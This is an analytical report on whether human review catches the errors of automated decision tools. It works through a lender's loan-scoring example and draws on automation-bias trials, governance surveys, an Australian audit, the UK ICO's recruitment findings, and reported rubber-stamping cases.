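### Designing the review

The lender has to choose whether reviewers see the recommendation before or after forming their own view. The EDPS suggests that operators could record their own decision first if the work is not urgent, which makes automation bias easier to detect. This should take little extra time if reviewers already read each file properly, so a large slowdown would probably mean they were not forming their own view before. Reviewers could still enter a hasty answer and change it once they see the recommendation, so the software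 should keep both answers.

Reviewing every file before the letter goes out gives each applicant a chance to have an error corrected. Checking a sample takes less work, but the EDPS notes that reviewers usually do it after the decisions have taken effect, and that people outside the sample may get no protection. A sample of files near the 6 per cent cut-off would cover the closest decisions but miss many of the errors from a fault that treats missing income as zero, because those applicants would look like very high risks, far from the cut-off. Any sample therefore needs some files drawn at random.

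A second reviewer can work in sequence, checking the first decision, or in parallel, without seeing it. Suppose each reviewer misses 40 per cent of the tool's errors. Two people working in parallel would together miss 16 per cent if their mistakes were independent, but more if both struggle with the same difficult files. In sequence, the second person may defer to the first. The AI Act requires separate confirmation by two people only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd, with some exceptions for police and border control. The EDPS recommends independent review by more than one person for all decisions with legal effects or a high impact on people's rights. The lender could start by adding a second reviewer for refusals of large loans.

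Requiring reviewers to give reasons for overrides produces useful evidence but discourages overriding. If accepting a recommendation takes one click and rejecting it takes a paragraph, a tired reviewer will accept. The control on refusal letters has this flaw, because the reviewer can confirm the listed factors with a click but must write out any other reason. The lender could instead require one sentence about the evidence for every refusal, whether or not the reviewer agrees with the tool. It should not demand a precise argument for every doubt. The Dutch Data Protection Authority notes that an experienced interviewer may start to doubt their own judgement of a job applicant whom an algorithm has scored 9, because a number is easier to explain than an impression.

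Planted test cases keep reviewers alert and measure what they catch. In X-ray screening, Threat Image Projection inserts fictional threats at unpredictable moments, and the operator learns at once whether they found them. The lender could plant 100 files a month with a wrong recommendation, such as one based on another person's bank statements, and make sure that no letter or money goes out. If reviewers caught 60, the team's true catch rate would probably be between 50 and 70 per cent. Each of the 17 reviewers would see only about six planted files a month, so it would take several months to judge anyone individually.

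The lender also has to count false alarms, since a reviewer who rejects every recommendation would catch every planted error. The planted errors should also be realistic in size. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checking AI ratings of teaching videos caught 44 per cent of planted errors, with a 10 per cent false-alarm rate. They spotted large errors more easily than small ones.

Reviewers also need somewhere to send a file they cannot settle. The EDPS recommends a formal route for disagreements between reviewers, or between a reviewer and a system that reports high confidence, with a documented way to break ties. If the lender sent every disagreement with such a system to a manager, reviewers would find it easier to agree with the system, so they should be able to override it first and escalate only when they want help. Escalating 3 per cent of files, at 20 minutes each, would take senior staff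 another 100 hours a month.

### Seventeen people or four

The earlier estimate of 11 staff was based on 10 minutes a file and about 150 hours of reviewing per person a month. Suppose the lender times its experienced staff and finds that a proper review with a written reason takes 12 minutes on average. After leave, training, meetings and breaks, each reviewer has 120 hours a month for files.

- Time needed: 10,000 × 12 ÷ 60 = 2,000 hours
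- Reviewers needed: 2,000 ÷ 120 = 16.7, or about 17 people

Four reviewers with 480 hours a month between them would have under three minutes for each file. Each would handle 2,500 files a month instead of about 600. Better training and a clearer screen might save a minute or two per file, but not plausibly the nine minutes needed.

| Arrangement | Files that get 12 minutes | Reviewers | What the lender could honestly tell applicants |
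|---|---|---|---|
| Review everything properly | 10,000 | 17 | Staff decide every application |
| Review all recommended refusals and a few approvals | 4,200 | 7 | Staff decide before we refuse anyone, and software approves most loans |
| Automate most decisions and review the rest properly | 2,400 | 4 | Software decides most applications |
| Review everything quickly | None | 4 | Staff look at each application for under three minutes |

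Hiring thirteen more reviewers is the simplest way to keep the promise that staff decide. If each reviewer costs the lender €5,000 a month, the total is €65,000 a month, or €6.50 per application. That may be affordable for a loan large enough to buy a van, but it could cancel the saving the tool was supposed to bring. The lender would also have to check that reviewers use the extra time.

Reviewers can check fewer files by concentrating on recommended refusals, where a mistake most obviously hurts the applicant. Checking all 4,000 would take seven reviewers a combined 800 hours, leaving 40 hours to check 200 of the 6,000 recommended approvals. However, a wrong approval can also do harm, by giving someone a loan they cannot repay. A sample of 200 would reveal a common fault but protect very few of these borrowers.

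The lender could also keep four reviewers and admit that it automates most decisions. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* supports this in principle, arguing that an action does not belong in a queue for human approval if a competent reviewer needs more time than the process allows. The lender would then have to meet the legal conditions for automated decisions, and the tool would have to be good enough to decide alone. The EDPS warns that organisations should not put a system into production if it needs frequent human correction to avoid harm. If independent validation showed that the loan tool needed such correction, the lender would have to repair it or hire more reviewers.

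If the tool passed, the four reviewers could deal with objections in the roughly 67 hours estimated earlier. They could spend the rest of their time on about 2,000 other files, some near the cut-off and some chosen at random. This is a better use of their time than hurrying through 10,000 reviews. Applicants would also know to ask for a person to review their case, which they have less reason to do if they believe a person has already refused them.

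## Does human review catch the machine's errors?

Human review makes decisions more accurate only if reviewers correct more errors than they add. Suppose a tool errs in a share *e* of yes-or-no cases. Reviewers catch a share *c* of its errors and wrongly overturn a share *f* of its correct answers. The final error rate is then:

*e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*f*

The final error rate includes the errors that reviewers miss and the errors they add. At the lender, a recommendation can count as wrong if a panel of senior credit officers would have decided the other way. If the tool gets 5 per cent of 10,000 applications wrong, it makes 500 errors. If reviewers catch 40 per cent of those errors but overturn 3 per cent of the tool's correct recommendations, they fix 200 errors and add 285. The final error rate is then 5.85 per cent, compared with 5 per cent for the tool alone.

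Review lowers the error rate when *ec* is greater than (1 − *e*)*f*. With a 5 per cent error rate, correct answers outnumber errors by 19 to 1, so the catch rate must be more than 19 times the rate of wrong overrides. With a 1 per cent error rate, it must be more than 99 times that rate, so a more accurate tool is harder to improve by review. For yes-or-no decisions, the condition is met when more than half of all overrides are right. In the example, only 200 of the 485 overrides are right.

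Wrong refusals and wrong approvals also do different amounts of harm. In the example, review would still reduce total harm if the average error that reviewers catch does more than about 1.4 times as much harm as the average error they add.

Besides catching errors, a reviewer can hear an objection and reverse a refusal, which gives the applicant a form of appeal and may make the decision more legitimate. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) points out that human oversight under Article 14 extends to fundamental rights. In hiring, for example, an overseer has to consider discrimination law as well as the provider's statistical measure of fairness. If the two conflict, someone has to decide which outcomes count as wrong before anyone can calculate a catch rate.

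### What people do with wrong advice

*LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 125 caseworkers from non-profit organisations in Los Angeles who help people apply for food stamps. Each answered 45 difficult multiple-choice questions about the rules. A randomly chosen control group of 31 worked alone, and the other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion beside each question. The researchers set the suggestions in advance so that the chatbots' accuracy ranged from 53 to 100 per cent. Caseworkers answered 49 per cent of questions correctly on their own and 76 per cent with the most accurate chatbots.

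Caseworkers' accuracy fell when the chatbot was wrong, which the average does not show. On the 35 questions for which some participants saw a wrong suggestion, caseworkers were right 38 per cent of the time unaided, 73 per cent with a correct suggestion and 18.5 per cent with a wrong one. Wrong suggestions cut accuracy on easy questions by about two-thirds, so many caseworkers gave wrong answers to questions they could probably have answered unaided. They also rejected good advice, answering only 65 per cent of hard questions correctly even when every suggestion was correct.

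*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which 46 physicians each answered 16 questions about skin conditions, then saw an answer with citations from a system called CORA and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent over 736 decisions. But the published counts imply that CORA's answer was right in 644 of those decisions, or 87.5 per cent. The physicians gave the right final answer in 31 of the 92 cases where CORA was wrong, and a wrong one in 67 of the 644 where CORA was right.

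The formula makes these results comparable. The last column below is *f* ÷ (*c* + *f*), the tool error rate above which people with these values of *c* and *f* improve on the tool.

| | Tool's errors caught | Correct answers overturned | Review helps if the tool errs in more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lender in the example | 40% | 3% | 7% of cases |
| Physicians with CORA | 34% | 10% | 24% of cases |
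| Caseworkers, 35 harder questions | 18.5% | 27% | 59% of cases |

CORA erred in 12.5 per cent of cases. The physicians would have started to improve on it only at an error rate of 24 per cent. But these are test questions, and the participants could not examine a patient or telephone a client. People's habits might also change with a much worse tool.

Physicians trained in AI can still be misled by its errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in 2025, with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course that included critical evaluation of AI output. All could consult ChatGPT's recommendations on six cases. For half the physicians, the researchers planted errors in three of the six. That group scored 73.3 per cent for diagnostic reasoning against 84.9 per cent for the others, an adjusted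 difference of 14 percentage points. About 70 per cent of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician. The trial had no group without AI, so it measures the effect of wrong advice but not the overall value of the tool.

Some studies found much less harm. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which pathologists lost accuracy after seeing the AI's prediction in only 32 of 5,264 observations (0.6 per cent). This figure is low partly because the model was wrong just 120 times. In 12 of those 120 cases, pathologists adopted the wrong prediction and did worse as a result. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports a less favourable result, also from pathology. In 560 assessments, experts switched to the AI's side of a diagnostic threshold 67 times, and 38 of those switches replaced a correct judgement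 with a wrong one.

Doctors may also behave differently at work than in a test. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports on a trial with real patients, in which a statistical classifier could hardly distinguish the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help from those of doctors who did not. This is good evidence against wholesale copying, but weaker evidence about whether doctors catch the chatbot's errors, because similar notes do not show how they reacted when it was wrong.

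### Together, but not better than the best

Doubts about human review predate these chatbots. In a 2022 survey of policies that require people to oversee government algorithms, Ben Green argued that people often cannot provide the required oversight. Gaube and colleagues, who cite Green, add that oversight can itself introduce errors and biases.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled the results of more than 100 experiments, most of which did not use generative AI. On average, people and AI together performed 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. The combination did better than either alone when people outperformed the AI, but worse than the AI alone when the AI outperformed people.

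In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated their earlier analysis for generative AI, covering 420 papers. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. In the 171 results that included a test of the AI alone, people with AI performed 0.35 standard deviations worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. Results varied widely between experiments. AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, but the pattern matches the earlier one, which came from almost entirely different studies.

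*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial with 50 physicians. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, the physicians scored 76 per cent with GPT-4 and 74 per cent without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians who worked without it. If the researchers had not tested GPT-4 alone, they might have concluded that it had little to offer.

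A lender could make the opposite mistake if it compares reviewers who use the tool only with reviewers who do not. It might see an improvement and credit the reviewers, when the tool would have done better alone. It needs to measure staff alone, the tool alone, and both together.

### Where people know something the tool does not

The case for human review is strongest where people have information that the system lacks. Grimon and Mills (2025, *Better Together?*) ran a randomised trial covering 4,681 children at a US child protection agency. Teams of social workers had minutes to decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. For a random set of families, the teams could consult a score from 1 to 20 that predicted the risk of a child's removal to foster care, but they were free to ignore it.

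Hospital admissions for injuries fell by 21 per cent among children whose cases included the algorithm's score, although the agency investigated no more families than before. Nearly all the benefit came in complicated cases. The social workers did not simply investigate the children with the highest scores. The algorithm used only the family's past records, while the team also knew what the caller had just reported. Notes from the meetings suggest that the score led teams to pay more attention to custody, to other children in the home and to recent changes.

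The trial is strong evidence that the tool helped social workers. The evidence that they made better decisions than the algorithm would have made alone is weaker, because the law did not allow a direct test. Grimon and Mills instead estimated how the algorithm would have performed, using assumptions that favoured it. Social workers with the score still did slightly better, but the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. The fairness estimates more strongly support human judgement. Following the score alone would have meant investigating considerably more Hispanic and low-income families than social workers did without the score, with no sign of a greater reduction in harm.

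The agency had deliberately limited the algorithm's information, and the workers knew what it left out. The lender could do something similar. If reviewers know that the model uses bank transactions but not the reasons behind them, they know to ask the applicant why two months were lean.

### Explanations, confidence displays and time to think

Explanations seem to make advice more persuasive, whether or not it is right. In the study of skin conditions, some physicians answered correctly at first and then saw a wrong answer from CORA. They kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases when they judged that CORA's citations did not support its answer, but in only 8 of 23 when they thought a citation did. Chanda and colleagues did not assign the citations at random, so the cases may have differed in other ways. Still, a lender should be careful about adding a fluent paragraph of reasons to every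 recommendation. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate and visual explanations did not remove that harm.

The format of an explanation may affect whether reviewers catch errors. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to work alone or with one of three kinds of output from GPT-4. Those who saw step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those who worked alone. A bare diagnosis or a list of five possible diagnoses did not significantly improve accuracy. When the leading diagnosis and its explanation were both wrong, radiologists who saw the list followed GPT-4's advice 80 per cent of the time, against about 30 per cent for the other two formats.

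Step-by-step reasoning had an advantage partly because GPT-4 was right more often in that format, in 80 per cent of cases compared with 75 per cent when it gave only a diagnosis. The advantage remained after a statistical adjustment for this difference, but it was no longer significant among cases in which all formats were equally right or equally wrong.

Warnings about particular cases look more promising. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial with 72 AI-trained physicians, in which ChatGPT's recommendations contained planted errors in three of six cases. Half the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and a traffic light for each case, based on ratings by three other language models. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest. The trial may overstate the benefit, since other models can probably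 spot a planted error more easily than a mistake they are prone to make themselves. The lender might get a comparable warning from a second model built on different data.

Asking people to decide first does not fully solve the problem either. Physicians in the CORA study recorded an answer before they saw the advice, but still abandoned 17 of the 48 correct answers with which CORA disagreed. *AI Consilium* also describes a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues that compared AI as a first opinion with AI as a second opinion. Both arrangements improved on conventional resources, but people working with the AI did not clearly outperform the AI alone.

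There is less direct evidence on forced reflection (making people pause or give reasons before they can accept a recommendation). In the child protection trial, the benefit was concentrated in cases that teams discussed for at least 15 minutes. But teams probably talked longest about the hardest cases, so the extra time may not have caused the benefit. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, time pressure left the rate of harmful switches at about 7 per cent but made the resulting errors larger. This suggests that more time could make errors smaller without making people less likely to defer.

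### Losing the skill to disagree

Reviewers usually need to know the right answer themselves to catch a system's error. In the CORA study, physicians caught 31 of the system's errors, all in cases they had answered correctly before seeing its advice. In the 44 cases where the physician and the system were both wrong at first, no physician ended with the right answer. If routine use of a tool weakens reviewers' unaided judgement, they should catch a smaller share of its errors.

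Experienced reviewers are somewhat less likely to be misled by a machine's errors. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct readings fell from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent among very experienced ones. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system.

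Loss of effort is a separate problem from loss of skill and can begin much sooner. Dell'Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, argued that people try less hard as AI becomes more accurate, so they can do worse with a better algorithm. The paper tested this in a field experiment in which 181 professional recruiters reviewed nearly 8,000 CVs. According to Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, the more experienced recruiters benefited from lower-quality AI and did worse than inexperienced ones when the AI was better. A lender could restore effort within weeks by changing workloads or incentives, but rebuilding lost skill would take longer.

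Short experiments cannot measure how fast skill fades. Vaccaro and colleagues caution that their pooled results do not establish effects on learning or skill retention. Grimon and Mills mention concerns about deskilling, but also research in which people learned to make better decisions by working with AI. Whether working with AI weakens or improves people's skills may depend on whether they still do the difficult part of the work themselves.

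The lender's quarterly tests on old files could reveal a decline in reviewers' skill, but 20 files a quarter give reviewers little practice. To give them more, the lender could also withhold the tool's recommendation on a random 5 per cent of new files, or 500 a month. New employees need this practice most, because someone who has never decided a loan without the tool has no earlier skill to preserve.

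### Biased overrides

Reviewers can make unfair decisions even with a fair tool, because they can override it to follow their own preferences. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues tested this with 1,411 banking and human resources professionals in Italy and Germany (*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*). Each participant chose one applicant from each of twelve pairs, for a loan or a job. Some worked alone, some had advice from a model that used gender and nationality, and some had advice from a model that left both out. The researchers told participants which model they had and warned that relying on the first model could lead them to discriminate.

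The warning did not change how often people followed the advice. Gaudeul and colleagues report that participants followed it 55 per cent of the time with both the fair and the biased model, slightly above the 50 per cent expected by chance in a choice between two people. Human oversight did not prevent discrimination by the biased model. The fair model reduced gender bias but not nationality bias, and Germans and Italians each tended to prefer applicants from their own country. In interviews, participants said they would put their company's interests before their own view of fairness if the two conflicted.

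Participants in a University of Washington experiment followed biased advice far more closely. They chose three of five candidates to interview. HRD's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* explains that the qualified candidates had equal credentials, and names or affiliations signalled their race. Without AI, participants chose candidates of different races at equal rates. With advice from a racially biased system, they chose the candidates it favoured up to 90 per cent of the time, according to *BiasLab* (2026). The researchers simulated the system to control how biased it was.

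Review can also make outcomes fairer. Kaya and Bogers studied 58,765 vacancies at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, where recruiters could look at an algorithm's suggested candidates before searching a database. Recruiters who used the suggestions and then searched produced more gender-balanced lists than either recruiters or the algorithm alone. The screen hid candidates' names, photos and gender, which may have helped. Recruiters chose when to use the suggestions, so the vacancies where they did may have differed from the rest. The study measured fairness, not the quality of the candidates.

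Overall override rates can hide this kind of bias. Suppose 1,000 of the lender's 6,000 recommended approvals a month are for foreign nationals. If reviewers overturn 3 per cent of these and 1 per cent of the rest, the overall rate is 1.3 per cent, which looks unremarkable. The lender therefore has to split overrides by group, and count approvals turned into refusals separately from refusals turned into approvals.

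### What an override rate can and cannot reveal

A low override rate can mean that the tool is very good or that reviewers hardly look. In the formula's terms, the override rate is *ec* + (1 − *e*)*f*, and quite different values of *e*, *c* and *f* can produce the same total.

| | Tool's error rate | Errors caught | Correct answers overturned | Override rate | Final error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
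| Good tool, alert reviewers | 1% | 80% | 0.2% | 1.0% | 0.4% |
| Poor tool, idle reviewers | 8% | 10% | 0.2% | 1.0% | 7.4% |
| Average tool, random overrides | 5% | 1% | 1% | 1.0% | 5.9% |

A higher override rate is no more reassuring. In the example at the start, reviewers overrode 4.85 per cent of recommendations from a tool that erred in 5 per cent of cases, yet most of the overrides were wrong.

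The lender also cannot assume that reviewers will override a tool more often when it gets worse. The caseworkers in Los Angeles reported following about 70 per cent of suggestions, and their agreement did not differ significantly between good and bad chatbots. Their impressions of a chatbot's accuracy barely correlated with its real accuracy (0.04, where 1 would be a perfect correlation). Asking reviewers whether they trust the tool would therefore reveal little about how accurate it is or how well they review it.

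The catch rate shows whether a low override rate reflects a good tool or inattentive reviewers. The lender can measure it directly by planting errors, and can estimate it for real errors by having a senior panel reread files without seeing the recommendation or the decision. At a 1 per cent override rate, the panel can read all 100 overridden files each month. It also needs to read a random sample of the 9,900 files in which reviewers accepted the recommendation, because these contain every error they missed.

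Suppose the panel agrees with 60 of the 100 overrides and finds 16 errors in a sample of 400 accepted files. That implies about 396 missed errors among all accepted files. The tool therefore made about 456 errors, and reviewers caught 60 of them, or 13 per cent. Allowing for chance in the sample, the true catch rate is probably between 9 and 20 per cent. The reviewers are missing most of the errors, so the low override rate does not show that the tool is nearly perfect.

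The reviewers still prevent slightly more errors than they introduce, because 60 overrides were right and 40 were wrong, so there are 20 fewer errors a month. If four reviewers cost €20,000 a month, the lender pays €1,000 for each error it avoids. It can compare that with the harm a wrong decision does and the cost of repairing the tool.

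## Are these arrangements followed in practice?

Whether organisations have governance structures, whether they use them and whether using them changes outcomes are separate questions. A lender's AI governance committee might hardly ever discuss the loan tool, or might discuss it every month without improving any decisions. Surveys can show roughly how many organisations have a committee or a responsible executive. Someone independent, such as an auditor or regulator, has to examine a committee's records and the process it oversees to find out whether it does its work. Showing that a committee makes a difference requires comparing similar organisations or teams with and without one.

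### How many organisations have the structures?

Most large companies can name an executive who is responsible for AI. Hinton (2026), in *About One In Six Companies Say No Executive Owns AI Governance*, reports on a survey of 514 heads of information security by IANS, a security research company, and Artico Search, an executive recruitment firm. Between 15 and 19 per cent of them, depending on company size, said that no single executive was accountable for AI governance. Where there was one, it was most often the head of security in companies with revenue below $1 billion (26 per cent of companies) and a chief AI officer or head of AI in those above $10 billion (22 per cent of companies).

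Estimates of how many organisations have an AI governance committee vary much more. IAPP, the privacy professionals' association, surveyed more than 670 people in 45 countries in spring 2024 and published the results with Credo AI, which sells AI governance software. The *AI Governance Profession Report 2025* (2025) states that 77 per cent of organisations were working on AI governance, but the *AI Governance Profession Report Infographic 2025* (2025) reports that only 39 per cent had an AI governance committee. Cisco (2026), which sells network and security equipment, surveyed over 5,200 technology and security professionals in 12 markets and found that 23 per cent of organisations lacked a dedicated committee. That would leave about 77 per cent with one, but only 12 per cent described their existing committees as mature and proactive.

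Committees have probably become more common since 2024, but the gap between 39 and 77 per cent is not a reliable measure of that growth, because the two surveys questioned different kinds of people in different places. "Working on AI governance" is also a loose criterion, since 30 per cent of the organisations in the IAPP survey that did not yet use AI said they were doing it.

McKinsey, a consultancy that advises companies on AI, surveyed about 500 organisations between December 2025 and January 2026 for its *State of AI trust in 2026* (2026). It asked how good their governance was as well as whether they had any, and rated their answers on four levels, from basic practices to a comprehensive programme. The average rating was 2.3, up from 2.0 a year earlier. Only about 30 per cent reached level 3 in governance.

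Hospitals use decision-support tools on patients every day, but not all of them test the tools they use. Nong and colleagues (2025) analysed the American Hospital Association's 2023 survey in *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals*. About 65 per cent of hospitals used predictive models. Of these, 61 per cent had tested a model's accuracy on their own data, and 44 per cent had tested for bias. In Australia, the law firm Mallesons cites the national audit office's finding in *AI governance in government* that 56 public bodies used AI in the year to June 2024. Of these, 36 had policies on AI governance, but only 15 had policies on AI assurance, meaning how to check that the systems work as intended.

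All these figures are self-reported. McKinsey's respondents were responsible for or had expertise in AI governance, risk or investment, so some were in effect assessing their own work. Most of the sponsors sell products or services that a governance gap would make more attractive. Respondents can also answer "yes" on the basis of almost any arrangement, including a committee that rarely meets.

Senior respondents may also not know what the work is like for reviewers. *The state of AI in 2026*, another McKinsey survey (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), asked 1,719 participants about their own experience of AI at work. Among middle managers and staff without managerial roles, 47 per cent reported at least one strain, such as mental fatigue or being overwhelmed by the volume of AI output, compared with 31 per cent of executives and senior managers. A governance survey that asks only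 executives could therefore miss overloaded reviewers.

### What auditors found at the Australian tax office

The Australian National Audit Office (ANAO) examined the Australian Taxation Office's use of AI in an audit published in February 2025. On paper, the tax office had most of the arrangements a governance survey would cover, including an automation and AI strategy, six data ethics principles and an ethics assessment that had been compulsory since January 2022 for new or significantly changed uses of data.

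The audit found that in May 2024 the organisation had 43 AI models in production that it had built itself. By August, 32 of them (74 per cent) still had no completed data ethics assessment. That percentage slightly overstates how often staff broke the rule requiring an assessment, because some of the models were older than the rule.

| Models in production | Number | Assessed | Not assessed |
|---|---|---|---|
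| New since January 2022 | 22 | 10 | 12 |
| Older, and significantly changed according to the tax office | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Older, and not significantly changed according to the tax office | 19 | 1 | 18 |
| Total | 43 | 11 | 32 |

The tax office read the rule as applying to 24 models, and its staff had skipped the compulsory assessment for 14 of them, or 58 per cent. ANAO doubted that reading because the office's guidance counted any update to the data or the model as a significant change. The rate of non-compliance is therefore between 58 and 74 per cent.

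The gap lasted partly because a data ethics team did not check which models should have had an assessment. The team kept a register of assessments that staff had started or finished, so it did not show those that nobody had started. The lender could avoid this by checking its AI inventory for tools without an assessment, but the inventory would have to be complete. ANAO found that the tax office also lacked sufficient central oversight of where it used AI.

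The auditors found similar gaps after approval. The tax office had approved its model development platform on condition that staff did further work to confirm that the security controls were effective. Staff started using the platform before finishing this work, and by June 2024 they had neither completed nor planned the rest. For two years nobody reviewed the cloud provider's reports on its own controls. ANAO found no evidence of continuing performance monitoring for the 14 models that the tax office built and deployed between July 2023 and May 2024.

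The tax office accepted all seven of the auditors' recommendations in full (ATO, 2025). In its reply, it described itself as a leading agency in data governance and noted that best practice for AI was still evolving. It had set up a governance committee in September 2024 and was planning a common approach to monitoring its models by December 2026.

The audit covered one agency, which ANAO chose because it uses technology extensively, so the percentages do not carry over to other organisations. ANAO also examined arrangements rather than results. It found that the office could not demonstrate that the 32 models were fair, but it did not show that any of them led to a taxpayer being treated wrongly.

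### What the ICO found in recruitment

The best evidence on whether people take part in decisions comes from the UK's data protection regulator, the ICO. For *Recruitment rewired*, published in March 2026, it gathered evidence from more than 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026. Most believed that their recruitment tools only supported decisions. But according to the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, the evidence indicated that in practice employers were using the tools to make decisions without any meaningful human involvement.

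These employers generally required hiring managers to look at each candidate's score and select by hand who went through to the next stage, rather than letting software send rejections. But managers with many applicants concentrated on the high scores. In one of the ICO's case studies, a tool rates candidates green, amber or red, and the manager is trained to review everyone. The manager reads the green candidates' answers, looks at some of the amber ones and glances at the red ones before rejecting those candidates. The ICO counts these rejections as solely automated, even though a person clicked the button.

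The same process can therefore give successful candidates a real review and the rest none. At the lender, an average review time would hide this difference. Suppose reviewers spend three minutes on each of 6,000 recommended approvals, because a bad loan costs money, and 30 seconds on each of 4,000 recommended refusals. The average is two minutes per file, but applicants recommended for refusal, who most need a review, get a quarter of that. The lender should report review times separately for approvals and refusals.

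Employers mistakenly thought they were not making automated decisions, so they had not put the legal safeguards for such decisions in place, according to ICO's *Key findings*. Candidates often received only general information about the tool or a link to another company's privacy policy. Many employers had not fully assessed whether their process was fair, although a few regularly reviewed outcomes for bias. Many did, however, have ordinary procedures for contesting a hiring decision.

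Employers took part in the ICO's work voluntarily, and it was not an audit or investigation. Those willing to show a regulator how they hire may well be more confident of their compliance than others, in which case the problem could be worse among other employers. The ICO says that "many employers" are likely relying on automated decisions and that "some" may have misjudged their tools, which is too imprecise to support a percentage. The ICO's *Automated decisions can streamline the hiring process* (2026) adds that the regulator wrote to 16 organisations, which all committed to act on its recommendations. A follow-up would be needed to establish whether they have done so.

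### Approval in seconds

Journalists have reported two cases in which people approved recommendations very quickly. *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (Rucker, Miller and Armstrong, 2023), an investigation for ProPublica and the Capitol Forum, reported that software at the US health insurer Cigna compared the diagnosis on certain claims with a list of tests and treatments that Cigna accepted for it. When a claim did not match the list, company doctors signed off the refusals in batches. Internal records showed that the doctors refused more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total.

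Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said the system was meant to speed up payment for routine tests, used simple sorting rather than AI, and did not deny anyone care because the check took place after treatment. These points are relevant to how much harm the system did, though a patient who has already had the test may still have to pay for it. They do not explain what a doctor could contribute in 1.2 seconds. If matching two codes settles the question, no doctor is needed, and Cigna could have described the refusals as automated.

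The other case involves lethal force. Abraham (2024) described a system called Lavender in the Israeli-Palestinian magazine *+972*, relying on six Israeli intelligence officers who spoke anonymously. They said that early in the war in Gaza the system had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a strike, mainly to check that the person was male. The officers also said the army knew from an earlier check that the system was wrong in about 10 per cent of cases.

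The Israeli army denied using an AI system to identify militants. It described the software as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said its rules required analysts to examine each target independently and verify that it was lawful.

The evidence in the Cigna case is stronger because it includes the company's own records of how many claims each doctor handled. The account of Lavender depends on people whom outsiders cannot identify or question. But the army's reply mostly concerns what its rules required, and the officers described what they did, so the rules could have required independent examination while officers spent only 20 seconds on a check. A log of when each recommendation was opened and approved would largely settle such a dispute, provided that someone outside the chain of command could read it.

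### Reviewing without maintaining the skill

Organisations seem to pay more attention to requiring review than to keeping people able to do it. *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (Bosch, Kazman and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 18 senior practitioners about generative AI in software engineering, held in March and April 2026. Their employers included a bank, a defence company, government bodies and software firms. The researchers used the interviews to build five-level scales, on which a higher level is not necessarily better. The two scales most relevant to reviewers are shown below.

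| Level | Human oversight | Maintaining skills |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nobody systematically reviews the output | Fewer juniors learn the work, and expertise is concentrated in senior staff |
| 2 | People step in after a problem | The organisation knows of the risk but does little about it |
| 3 | People review output before it takes effect | It tracks the effects on skills and offers some training |
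| 4 | People monitor and step in exceptionally | It redesigns roles and training to preserve skills |
| 5 | People set aims and limits, and the AI works within them | Renewing expertise is part of normal operations |

Level 3 was the usual practice for oversight everywhere. For skills, most organisations were at level 1 or 2, a few were making efforts at level 3, and none had reached level 4. The bank required a human in the loop for every AI system, but its engineering lead described employees who had handed their core thinking to AI and could no longer evaluate its output critically. The bank was one of the few organisations that tracked this problem.

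Eighteen interviews are too few to show how common this is, and the ratings rely on what practitioners said about their own employers. Also, unlike loan officers, software engineers can often check a program by running it. Still, the combination is worrying, because the physicians in the CORA study caught the system's errors only in cases they had first answered correctly themselves.

Bosch and colleagues also propose that governance works when the authority an organisation gives AI matches what its testing, data controls, technical containment and human oversight can support. They argue that too much authority leads to trouble, and that more controls than the AI needs cause delays. This is plausible, but they offer it as a hypothesis for others to test. They also treat skills as background rather than as one of the main constraints, which seems to underestimate their importance, given that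 reviewers are losing the ability to disagree.

### Do outcomes differ?

None of these surveys, audits or interviews shows that governance structures cause fewer incidents or better decisions, and the only evidence of a link is a few correlations. ANAO and the ICO did not measure outcomes, and the randomised trials of human review tested tools, warnings and explanations, not committees or executives.

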